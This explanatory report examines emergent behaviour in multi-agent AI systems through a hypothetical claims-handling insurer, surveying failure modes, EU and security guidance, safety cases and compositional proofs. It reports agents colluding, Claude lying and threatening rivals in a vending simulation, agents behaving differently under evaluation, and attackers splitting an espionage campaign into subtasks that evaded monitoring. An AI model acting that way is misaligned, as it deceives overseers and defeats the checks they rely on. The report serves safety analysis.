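# Emergent behaviour in multi-agent AI systems and the limits of characterising it before deployment

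## What multi-agent systems are and what emergence means in them

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more AI agents that can affect one another's actions or knowledge. The agents may exchange messages, pass work down a chain, or interact only by reading and writing the same files. Some companies build such systems on purpose, to split a long task among specialised agents. Others end up with them gradually, as agents that different teams installed begin to interact through a shared calendar or codebase. In both cases, the group can behave in ways that no agent does when it runs alone, and researchers call such behaviour emergent. Emergent behaviour makes it harder to decide whether to approve a system before deployment, because tests of individual agents can miss it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) observes that developers build and test AI systems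 in isolation even though those systems will soon interact.

### Agents, handoffs and shared components

In this report, an agent is a large language model inside a software loop. The model writes a next step, the software carries it out through a tool (a database query or a bank transfer, for example) and returns the result to the model as new text, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, classes a system without this loop as a prompt or a workflow, not an agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook, defines an agent as a language model plus a harness, which is the code that builds the prompts, calls the tools and tracks the task's progress. To say that an agent "plans"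 or "decides" is shorthand for the text the model produces and what the harness does with it. One specification can run many times, and each running copy counts as a separate agent because it has its own context.

A hypothetical insurer handles claims with four agents. An intake agent reads what the customer sends and opens a claims file. An assessor compares the file with the policy and sets an amount. A payment agent sends the money, and a reviewer checks the assessor's decision and can stop the payment. All four run on the same base model and work from the same claims file. They also share one payment credential, the digital key that lets software move the insurer's money.

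When the intake agent asks the assessor to value the damage from a burst pipe, it delegates, which means it gives another agent a task and some authority to act. A handoff is the point at which the work or information passes from one agent to another. Reid and colleagues contrast a claims-triage agent that passes on a record with fixed fields (claim number, policy number, incident date, amount, documents) with one that passes on a paragraph of prose. The form matters a good deal because software can check a record for an empty field and send it back, whereas a gap in a paragraph is easy to miss, and the next model may fill it with a guess.

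The base model, the claims file and the credential are shared components, which means that several agents depend on them. They link agents that never exchange a message. If the assessor writes a wrong date into the claims file, the reviewer reads the same wrong date. The configuration is the exact set of models, prompts, tools, permissions and links that the system runs with. If the insurer moves to a new version of the base model, or lets the reviewer edit files as well as read them, the configuration changes, even though the diagram still shows the same four boxes.

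### Weak emergence

Philosophers have argued about emergence since at least the 1920s. Strong emergence is the idea that a whole can have causal powers over its parts that do not come from the parts. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, called this "uncomfortably like magic" and proposed a more modest notion. In his account, a system has small parts and a rule, the microdynamic, that governs how they change from one moment to the next. A large-scale property of the system is weakly emergent if, and only if, one can derive it from the rule and the system's external conditions "but only by simulation", which means applying the rule repeatedly and observing whether the property appears.

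Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that the mathematician John Conway devised. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only with two or three living neighbours. Some patterns are easy to predict, such as a two-by-two block, which never changes. The R pentomino is much harder to predict. It starts with five living cells, then expands, scatters debris and throws off small shapes that travel across the grid. Bedau asks whether it grows indefinitely, and as far as he knew, the only way to find out was to let the pattern run.

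Every cell obeys the rule throughout, and anyone with a record of the run can explain each step afterwards. Similarly, if the insurer's four agents pay one claim twice, some model output and some line of code led to each transfer. An engineer who has the trace (the recorded sequence of the agents' messages, reasoning and actions) may well be able to work out how the double payment happened, but could not easily have foreseen it from the four agents' specifications.

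Other philosophers define weak emergence differently. In *Varieties of Emergence*, David Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the principles at the lower level, so whether it counts as emergent depends on the observer. Bedau had ruled this out because even an imaginary supercalculator, far faster than any human, would still have to simulate the system. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain thinks the need for simulation is not enough. The large-scale states must also be compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than the full list of small-scale states captures them.

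Bedau's strict version is too demanding for groups of language-model agents, because it would require a proof that no shortcut exists. In a footnote, he mentions a looser variant, in which the behaviour can in principle be derived without simulation, but only in far more steps than any human could grasp. This is close to the engineer's position. Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole system that arises from interaction, that no agent shows when run alone, and that people in practice find only by running or simulating the whole system. Some problems between agents fall outside this definition. For example, anyone who reads the insurer's list of permissions can see that the shared credential would let the intake agent send money. But to find out whether the agent ever does so during a year of claims, someone would have to run or simulate the system.

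AI researchers also use "emergent" for something quite different. In 2022 Wei and colleagues applied the word to abilities that larger language models have, that small ones lack, and that nobody could predict by extrapolating from the small ones. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition, where a model with six billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Later work found that some of these jumps become smooth curves when success is measured more continuously, though other researchers doubt how far that finding extends. This debate is about separate models of different sizes, each tested alone, and has no bearing on what several agents do together. Krakauer and colleagues add that emergence in complexity science does not require an abrupt change.

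### What "fully characterised" would have to mean

Characterising a system means describing, with evidence, how it behaves across the conditions it will meet. Bedau's account of external conditions helps show how much more a full characterisation would require. For the insurer, those conditions include the initial state of the claims file, every claim that arrives, the order in which claims arrive, and every reply from an outside tool. They also include chance effects, because language models usually pick their words partly at random, and Bedau counts each accidental effect in a non-deterministic system as an external condition.

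One run of the system therefore shows what happens under one stream of conditions. The statement "This system never pays a claim twice" covers many more streams. It resembles what Bedau calls a weakly emergent law, which nobody can derive without simulations across many initial conditions. A full characterisation would be a set of such statements about one stated configuration, all true for every stream of conditions that the system will encounter in use.

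The number of conditions quickly becomes unmanageable. If only 20 yes-or-no facts distinguish one claim from another, there are 1,048,576 kinds of claim and about 1.1 trillion ordered pairs. Pairs matter because the first claim can leave something in a shared file or memory that changes how the agents treat the second. Nearly all of those combinations are surely harmless, but the insurer can't easily tell which ones are not.

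A good theory of agent groups would let a developer characterise a system from a handful of measurements, with far fewer runs. As Krakauer and colleagues point out, fluid dynamics predicts how a liquid flows from a few bulk quantities, without following individual molecules, and economists can forecast recessions (imperfectly) without tracking every household. Science is some way from a comparable theory of agent groups. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Gradient Institute report, cites fundamental limits in the scientific understanding of even the underlying language models. It advises building confidence step by step, from several kinds of assessment whose results agree. This can give enough confidence to justify a particular use, but it does not give a complete description of the system.

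### How groups of agents fail

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to act together. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for the others. Collusion is cooperation that the people in charge do not want, such as cooperation between competing sellers in a market.

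A small driving experiment illustrates miscoordination. Researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull to the left. A vision model described each road scene to both. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations before fine-tuning and in 31 of 40 afterwards. This shows that two agents with the same aim can fail to coordinate even when each correctly follows its own rule. The 77.5% failure rate doesn't indicate how often real systems miscoordinate, because the models are old and the researchers deliberately gave them conflicting rules.

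Miscoordination, conflict and collusion could all occur at the insurer. If the assessor records amounts after subtracting the customer's excess and the payment agent subtracts it again, this miscoordination leaves every customer with too little, even though both agents are working towards a correct payment. Conflict could arise if the insurer scores the intake agent on speed and the reviewer on money saved, because the two might send files with too little information back and forth while customers wait. In collusion, the reviewer and the assessor would fall into a habit of approving each other's work, and the insurer would lose the check it relies on the reviewer to provide. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating, but they are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which more capable agents may make worse.

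A classification by goals leaves out some failures, as its designers acknowledge. Suppose the reviewer approves a bad claim because it runs on the same base model as the assessor and misreads the same sentence in the same way. This looks like collusion from outside, but the agents' goals play no part in it. Agents with something in common tend to make the same mistake on the same input, which is called correlated error. Hammond and colleagues cover such cases in a separate list of seven risk factors, which are conditions that make failures more likely. Correlated failure comes under "network effects", and the other six are information asymmetries, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security.

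In the Gradient Institute's 2025 report, by contrast, only one of the six failure modes, "mixed motive dynamics", depends on what the agents are trying to achieve. The other five are cascading errors, communication failures, shared blind spots, conformity, and wrong assumptions about what another agent knows. Reid and colleagues justify this emphasis by arguing that most of the risk organisations currently face comes from unreliable agents, and much less from agents that scheme. For a system like the insurer's, where one company sets all the goals, their list is probably more useful.

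### Who governs the group

How much anyone can learn about a multi-agent system, or change in it, depends on who controls the agents. The Gradient Institute's 2026 report distinguishes three settings by the least governance that any two agents in an interaction have in common.

| Setting | Who governs | Basis for trust between the parties | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | The organisation knows where each agent came from | That organisation |
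| Federated | Several organisations accept shared rules | The shared framework vouches for members | Each organisation for its own agents, plus the framework |
| Open | Nobody governs the whole | Verification, or no trust at all | Each organisation for its own agents, plus voluntary collective action |

The insurer as described belongs in the first row because it can assemble all four agents in a test environment and read every trace. If it connects its assessor to the agents of a network of repair firms under a common contract, it moves to the second row and can no longer inspect everything that affects its own payments. It can also move to the third row unintentionally. Reid and colleagues warn that a service built for human customers gains an extra, independently governed agent as soon as a customer uses one to communicate with it, and they report that consumer agents have begun to use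 companies' services. For the insurer, a claimant's personal assistant that fills in the claim form is a fifth agent that it has never tested.

### How common such systems are

In early 2025 Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as "still relatively rare". Later that year, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues published the most detailed evidence on practice, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). They interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use. In 16 of the 20 case studies, the developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. Of the surveyed systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened, and only about 8% mainly served other software or agents. One case is close to the insurer example but works on the clinicians' side. It prepares their requests for insurance approval in a fixed order of coverage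 lookup, medical necessity review and risk identification. A majority of the surveyed systems (59%) combined several models, but that is weak evidence of how many agents they had, since one agent can call several models and four agents can share one. The sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks, and Pan and colleagues advise against reading the percentages as fixed rates of prevalence.

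The Gradient Institute asked about coordination more directly. In consultations with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, Reid and colleagues found that organisations had plenty of agents, but that in mid-2026 "multi-agent coordination by design is rare". Coding tools were one exception, since they start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Some customer-facing systems also passed a query from a router agent to a specialist, usually in a single handoff that included the whole context, and often with only one agent active at a time. This evidence comes from a small number of conversations. Reid and colleagues thank ten people for advice on industry practice.

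Newer surveys show more agents in use but don't count how many of them interact. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), reported in August that 40% of respondents from large organisations were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. About two in ten of all respondents said their organisations were scaling coding agents, the products in which the Gradient Institute found deliberate delegation. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending in real time* (Plumb, 2026) reported in the same month that the median enterprise runs three agent orchestration platforms at once.

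The insurer's four-agent system is thus somewhat ahead of ordinary practice, although firms already run each of its elements. "Rare" also describes only systems that are designed to coordinate. Reid and colleagues note that productivity agents working for different people in one organisation can already interact through shared documents, calendars and code, and a company that never set out to build a multi-agent system has little reason to test for one.

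## What governance documents record about interacting agents

A company deciding what to test and document about interacting agents can consult a law, a code of practice and several sets of official guidance, which differ in what someone has to assess. A document about a model describes one component of the insurer's claims system, while a document about the whole system should also cover the handoffs, the claims file and the shared credential.

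### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its most detailed duties on the providers of high-risk systems. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A system can be high-risk because it forms part of a regulated product or because of its purpose. Annex III of the Act gives an exhaustive list of high-risk purposes in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. Its entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. An insurer's four agents that settle claims for burst pipes do neither, so they would probably fall outside the category even though they send money to customers. If the same company used four linked agents to set health premiums, the high-risk duties would apply.

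The European Commission's current text of *Article 9* requires risk management throughout a high-risk system's life. The provider must identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" of using the system as intended, evaluate them along with the risks of foreseeable misuse, add any others that monitoring finds after release, and adopt measures against them. It must also test the system before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it set in advance. The standard is that the residual risk, for each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable".

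Article 9 does not mention other AI systems. However, Recital 65, which explains the article's purpose, includes risks from "the interaction between the AI system and the environment within which it operates", which, for an agent, can include other agents.

Annex IV, which lists what the technical documentation must contain, is more explicit. The provider must describe how the system interacts, or could interact, "with other AI systems" that are not part of it, and how its own software components feed into one another. The documentation must also cover the system's version, its "foreseeable unintended outcomes", changes over its lifetime, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Under Article 72, the provider's monitoring after release must include, where relevant, "an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems". The Act's clearest requirement to analyse interaction,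 rather than only describe it, therefore applies after deployment.

None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the deadlines when it came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. It is too early to know how providers will fill in the entry on other AI systems.

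The Act's wording leaves open whether four linked agents are one system or four. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the agents as one system if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Because "split architectures are assessed as a whole", the insurer could not escape the rules by dividing premium-setting into four tasks that look harmless separately. Functions that are purely procedural and "genuinely separable" can stay exempt.

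This closes one loophole but does not cover agents that different companies control. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren's policy brief for the Mila research institute in Quebec, points out that such agents can create collective risks even when no single configuration serves a high-risk purpose. In that case, no provider has a duty to assess what the agents do together.

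### Codes and guidance on models and agents

A separate part of the Act, on general-purpose models, covers the insurer's base model. Those rules have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets out how model providers can comply. According to Nugteren, the code lists collusion and miscoordination among the propensities (a model's tendencies) that providers should evaluate. It also lists interaction with other AI systems as a relevant capability, and techniques for safe ecosystems of agents as a kind of mitigation.

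The code assesses individual models, and Nugteren objects that a propensity test cannot detect dynamics that exist only when models interact. That depends somewhat on the test. A developer could look for collusion by putting several copies of its model in one simulated market. It would learn something about how those copies interact, but not what the model does alongside another company's model or with the insurer's prompts and claims file.

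Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in 2026. According to Nugteren, the framework recognises that system-level risks can arise when several agents interact, because one agent's mistake can quickly cascade to the others.

The strongest statements about groups of agents come from the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with the American, British, Canadian and New Zealand security agencies. The agencies regard an agentic system as a combination of models, people, guardrails, data, tools and hardware, and warn that security risks often come from interactions between these parts. They write that "traditional component-level analysis is insufficient". They recommend red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) with several agents, evaluations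 with and without other agents present, and System Theoretic Process Analysis. In this method, analysts map what controls each action and ask how an instruction could cause harm, for example by arriving too late. At the insurer, the reviewer might correctly order a stop just after the payment agent has correctly sent the money, and inspecting either agent would reveal no fault.

The agencies say reliable validation is "nearly impossible" because many current evaluations are sensitive to small changes in wording, vary by scenario and only partly capture real conditions. They advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and planning on the assumption that agents may behave unexpectedly. The insurer falls short of this guidance in at least two ways. Its agents move money, and they share one credential, whereas the agencies want every agent to have its own identity and keys. The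 agencies also suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, but this would help the insurer less than it seems to if the approving agents ran on one base model and made the same errors.

For general risk management, the agencies refer readers to the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, before language-model agents were in wide commercial use. Its unit of analysis is the AI system. Under the framework, organisations should document the risks they will not or cannot measure. The insurer, for example, might record that nobody has tested the claims system with customers' own AI assistants.

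| Document | Main unit of assessment | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | A system, including linked agents that serve one high-risk purpose under the draft guidelines | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code of practice | A general-purpose model | Voluntary, but the duties behind it are in force |
| Singapore's framework | Agents and the system they form | Guidance |
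| Five-country security guidance | The whole system, including people and tools | Guidance |
| NIST's risk framework | An AI system | Voluntary |

### What system cards contain

For most companies, the system card is the most detailed public document about the model their agents use. The developer publishes it with the model and reports capabilities, tests and known risks. The card cannot describe the insurer's claims system, because the insurer adds the prompts, tools, permissions and links itself, but the card could still report how copies of the model behave when they interact.

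Few system cards report tests of interacting agents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson found only two examples. One was in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, which included some basic tests of what several agents can achieve together. The other was Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which models run competing vending businesses. Anderson adds that testing one agent might bring out the same worrying behaviour, but could not show how a larger group would develop.

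The finding covers cards up to late August 2026, and Anderson does not list the ones he checked. Developers have released more models since then, so the count may be out of date. The finding also covers only what developers publish, and a developer may have tested groups of agents without reporting it in the card, or may have reported more to a regulator. The insurer still has to choose a base model on the public record, and it can learn very little from that record about how four copies will work together.

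### Why a document cannot prove a full characterisation

Suppose the insurer goes well beyond its legal duties by completing every entry in Annex IV, testing all four agents together and keeping the traces. To prove that the resulting file fully characterises the system, the insurer would still have to show that the file's statements hold for every stream of conditions the system will meet.

The file lists possible failures. The insurer can add to the list but cannot show that it is complete. Testing a listed failure, or adding a control against it, gives information about that failure and perhaps about similar ones. To rule out any others, the insurer would have to derive the system's whole behaviour from its specification or try every combination of conditions, and neither is practical for a system with emergent behaviour.

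Engineers can still prove some properties of the ordinary software that agents use. If the bank-transfer code rejects any second payment with the same claim number, an engineer can prove from the code that no claim number is ever paid twice, whatever the agents write. However, the agents could open two claim numbers for one burst pipe. Such proofs are worth having because they limit the damage from behaviour that nobody listed, although they do not describe that behaviour.

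The insurer's evidence also applies to the configuration it tested, and small changes to that configuration can matter a great deal. Anderson reports that Claude began to lie, form cartels and threaten rivals in Vending Bench Arena after Anthropic added training meant to make it resist hostile agents. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to the combination of that training and some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when it left out both for Opus 4.8. An insurer that had tested its agents on one version would have had poor evidence about the next.

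Under the Act, a provider records the system's version and its changes, and a substantial modification can require a new assessment. Nugteren notes that this treats modifications as separate events, whereas agents with memory may adapt continuously. At the insurer, every claim changes the shared file, so by Friday the agents may be working from material that was not in the file when the engineers tested them on Monday. The insurer could freeze the model and the prompts and clear the memory each night, which would make the system somewhat less useful, but it could not stop its customers' assistants from changing.

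The insurer also cannot read those assistants' prompts and may not know which models they run on. Nugteren's point applies here too: providers cannot document behaviour that arises only from interaction with systems outside their control, or test against every possible partner.

Pooling information would help, but Nugteren finds no mechanism in the Act for providers to share what their monitoring reveals. Incidents are also reported separately, by providers of general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office and by providers of high-risk systems to national authorities. Even full access to information would not always show what caused a failure. Nugteren cites a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which the best automated method, working from logs of failed tasks, identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%.

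A record that someone ran a test does not establish what the test could have detected. Suppose the insurer runs 1,000 claims, clears the claims file after each one and finds no double payments. If double payments happen only when an earlier claim leaves something in the file, this test could not have found one, yet the signed report would look as reassuring as a report on a much better test. Annex IV usefully requires providers to explain why their performance metrics are appropriate, but a good metric can't make up for a test that never creates the conditions for failure.

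Engineers can measure a test's sensitivity by planting faults. If they plant 50 faulty handoffs and the test detects 30, it has missed 40% of them. That figure is weak evidence of how well the test detects other kinds of fault. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also warn that agents may act differently under evaluation. Even a sensitive test can miss rare failures that do not occur while it runs.

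### Reasonable care and acceptable risk

A regulator could fairly reply that the EU AI Act does not require proof. Article 9 covers only known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. Some risk may remain if it is acceptable. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* interprets the Act as a set of controls shaped by precaution and proportionality, under which providers must anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse and take measures that reflect the state of the art. On this view, the insurer's file is evidence that it looked for risks where a competent company would, reduced those it reasonably could and made a defensible judgement about the rest.

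This is right about the law, and the standard is sensible, because requiring proof would keep every multi-agent system off the market, along with much other complex software. Still, someone has to judge the *overall* residual risk, including the risk from failures missing from the list. Neither Article 9 nor Annex IV contains a method for estimating that risk. The insurer can add up the risks it has identified, but its allowance for the others will be largely a matter of opinion.

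Nugteren argues that as multi-agent deployment becomes standard practice, companies will find it harder to call interaction risks unforeseeable. Hidden coordination between agents, for instance, is already hard to call unforeseeable, because OpenAI researchers have described how their agents coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

Nugteren wants providers to consider how a system behaves under competitive pressure, with conflicting instructions, and alongside systems that pursue different objectives, but she does not conclude that they must test against every possible partner. Model providers would document the interaction properties they know about and disclose where they have done no multi-agent testing. The companies that build and deploy complete systems would be mainly responsible for testing in their own environments, since they can see what those environments contain.

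This division of work seems practical for the insurer. It could test the intake agent with a few popular consumer assistants, list them with the dates in its file, and state that it had tested no others, so that readers would know what the evidence covers.

### Safety cases

A safety case goes further than a file of test results by setting out the argument that connects the results to a conclusion. Engineers have long used safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. A safety case starts with a claim about a particular system in a particular use, divides it into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and states the assumptions the argument needs. A defeater is a doubt that would undermine the argument if it proved correct. A good safety case lists the known defeaters and the response to each.

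The insurer might claim that fewer than 5 in every 1,000 claims end in a wrong payment. In its tests, the assessor sets a wrong amount in 2% of claims, and the reviewer catches 90% of the wrong amounts that engineers plant in the file. If the reviewer does equally well on the assessor's real mistakes, the rate of wrong payments is

2% × 10% = 0.2%, or 2 in every 1,000 claims.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches the assessor's own mistakes as easily as the planted ones, which a table of test results would probably not mention. This assumption could fail because both agents run on the same base model, so their errors may be correlated. If the reviewer catches only half of the assessor's real mistakes, the rate becomes 2% × 50% = 1%, or 10 in every 1,000, and the insurer's claim is false even though no test result has changed.

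Once the doubt is in writing, the insurer can test the reviewer on mistakes that the assessor really made, or run the reviewer on a different model and measure again. If the insurer replaces the base model, its engineers can see from the case that both percentages came from the old one and need new tests. The case also records assumptions about other parties. The insurer might assume that fewer than one claim in ten comes from an AI assistant, monitor the share, and reopen the case if it rises above that.

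A safety case does much less to address incompleteness. Its writers can list only the defeaters, or doubts about the argument, that they or their critics have thought of, so this list may be incomplete just as the list of failures may be. Stating an assumption about a stranger's agent also doesn't allow anyone to inspect that agent.

Anderson describes a defeater that could affect AI developers' own safety cases. Some arguments rely on evidence that current models do not pursue one harmful goal consistently across different contexts. According to Anderson, this evidence would not rule out a large number of agents turning harmful together, because they would not need a lasting common goal. Many agents may share an environment, such as a company's main code repository, and something in it could make them all misbehave at about the same time.

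He admits that part of his case is speculative because investigations of the recent incidents are still under way, and he notes one study that found the spread of bad behaviour between agents easy to mitigate at present. He considers Anthropic's August 2026 risk report broadly reasonable about current risks, although he thinks it underestimates widespread correlated failures. He advises that the model monitoring a group of agents should always differ from the model the agents run on, and should ideally come from a different model family. The insurer's reviewer runs on the same model as the agents it reviews.

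## Why safe agents need not form a safe system

The insurer's safety case combined separate figures for the assessor and the reviewer, and it failed if their errors were correlated. A safety case can also fail when every agent acts correctly by its own rules. Reid and colleagues wrote in 2025 that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Computer scientists call this a failure of composition. A property composes if the whole system has it whenever every part does.

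The problem has a simple formal statement. Let φᵢ be the property that agent i satisfies and Φ the property that the company wants from the system. Tests or proofs about individual agents can establish that

agent 1 satisfies φ₁, agent 2 satisfies φ₂, …, agent n satisfies φₙ.

To conclude that the agents satisfy Φ when they run together, the company also needs to know that each agent keeps its property when the others are present and that φ₁ to φₙ together imply Φ, but neither is guaranteed.

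### How two kept rules lead to an £8,000 payment

Suppose the insurer wants to pay no more than £5,000 on any claim. It tells the assessor never to approve a request above £5,000, and the payment agent never to pay without approval. A customer then claims £4,000 for a burst pipe.

| Step | What happens | Total paid on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The payment agent requests approval for £4,000 and the assessor gives it | £0 |
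| 2 | The payment agent sends the money. The bank pays, but its confirmation never arrives and the request times out | £4,000 |
| 3 | The payment agent takes the timeout for a failure and resubmits the claim. The assessor approves £4,000 again | £4,000 |
| 4 | The payment agent sends the newly approved £4,000 | £8,000 |

Both agents followed their rules, since each approval was below £5,000 and each payment had an approval. The reviewer may well not object either, because £4,000 is the correct amount for the damage each time it checks. The fault is that the rules apply to single requests and single payments, while the insurer cares about the total.

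The lost confirmation is an old problem in computing. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes the same sequence, in which a payment succeeds, the response is lost and a retry makes the payment again. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when software repeats a request, so the bank can recognise and ignore the repeat. This would help the insurer only if the payment agent kept the same key after the second approval. If the agent treats the newly approved request as a new payment and gives it a new key, the bank will pay again.

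Agents can also fail as a system when no message is lost. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial firm that must keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals away from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent, whose reply contains related information. The advisory agent now holds both pieces of information, which breaches the required separation even though neither agent broke a rule. Ordinary access control would not prevent this, because it decides which actions an agent may take, usually without considering what happened before.

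Attackers can exploit the same gap. Anderson cites the hacking group GTG-1002, which used Claude to split a cyber-espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and had other Claude agents carry them out. Anthropic's monitoring did not detect the campaign from the individual subtasks.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) uses three elements to prove that safe agents can form an unsafe system. One agent has capability u₁, another has u₂, and anyone with both can reach a forbidden outcome f. Each agent is safe alone, but together they can reach f. At the insurer, u₁ could be the intake agent's permission to edit the bank details on a claim, and u₂ the payment agent's permission to send money to the account listed on the claim. Together, the two agents can send money to any account.

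Spera, who has a provisional patent on a related checking method, calls this the first formal proof for systems of AI capabilities, but acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have known the underlying fact for decades. In 900 recorded tool-use tasks from public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. This suggests the structure behind the proof is common, but the figure doesn't measure how often it leads to harm.

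### When separate guarantees do add up

Engineers can sometimes prove that parts combine safely. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they prove that a part behaves well under stated assumptions about its surroundings, and then prove that the other parts satisfy those assumptions. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must issue refunds only within an authorised limit, assuming that another service supplies valid information about that limit.

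The standard notation ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ means that component C guarantees G under assumption A. For the insurer, an engineer would try to prove two statements:

⟨no assumption⟩ assessor ⟨every approval is for at most £5,000⟩

⟨every approval is for at most £5,000⟩ payment agent ⟨no claim costs more than £5,000⟩

If both statements were true, the system would respect the limit, because the assessor guarantees exactly what the payment agent's statement assumes. But the proof about the payment agent fails. It would have to show that the agent never resubmits a claim after money has gone out, and after a timeout the agent can't tell whether it has. The method therefore exposes the fault before the insurer pays anyone.

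Agents can also rely on each other. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each learning agent must meet its own obligation, assuming that all the others meet theirs, and software restricts the actions each agent can take. Although this sounds circular, it can work for rules of the form "this never happens". If every agent keeps its rule at each step as long as the others have kept theirs up to then, no agent can be the first to break one.

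*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) shows how to repair a case like the insurer's. Its system puts ordinary software between an agent and its tools, and this software runs an action only if it can verify the agent's proof that the action respects the contract. The payment component records every instruction in a protected register before sending it, and keeps the entry after a timeout because the instruction may still produce a charge. With such a register, the insurer's software would count the first £4,000 as spent and refuse a second payment that would bring the total to £8,000. If the first payment had failed, the customer would have to wait until someone confirmed the failure.

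This guarantee holds even if the agent is malicious, because the proof does not depend on what the agent intends or how it reasons. However, the bank must respect the limit on each instruction, and there must be no other route to the money. The insurer's shared credential breaks the second condition, since any of the four agents could use it to pay without making an entry in the register. Ciliberto and colleagues also warn that parts with separate records can still affect each other. For example, a merchant may collect an earlier payment while the agent is booking a hotel, so a proof about the booking has to allow for money leaving the account in the meantime. Their construction covers one agent under one contract.

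### Why the assumptions are hard to state for language-model agents

An assumption is useful in a proof only if it has a precise meaning. Suppose the payment agent writes to the assessor, "The payment for the burst pipe didn't go through, please approve again." This could mean that the bank refused the payment or that its outcome is unknown, and the assessor's model has to choose between these meanings. A fixed field for the payment's status would remove some of the ambiguity, provided "unknown" was an option.

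Translating ordinary language into formal statements is unreliable. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning, though more than 90% had correct syntax. They rate the certainty of that evidence as very low because it comes from a single benchmark. Mistranslation is still a real danger, because even a correct proof about a mistranslated rule gives false assurance.

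Some assumptions concern details a designer could easily overlook. In a test environment from *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a tool for publishing social media posts honours idempotency keys on only one platform. On another, a new post can take up to three minutes to appear in the list of posts, so an agent that sensibly checks the list after a timeout may find nothing and publish the post again.

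The wording of a tool can also change whether an agent keeps its side of a contract. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid idempotency key to reuse after a timeout, along with an extra key that they should have ignored. When the extra key was labelled "Alternative key string", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions. When the label was "Candidate recovery key", it did so in only 10 of 40, although the tool's guarantee had not changed. Two related models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly all 40 times. The tasks were synthetic, and the failure doesn't affect every model. But an engineer who had proved the retry procedure correct would have had no reason to expect a label to matter.

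For agents that behave partly at random, a guarantee can at best hold with some probability. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, use a bound that needs no assumption of independence. If three safeguards each hold with probability 0.99, all three hold together with probability at least

0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.97.

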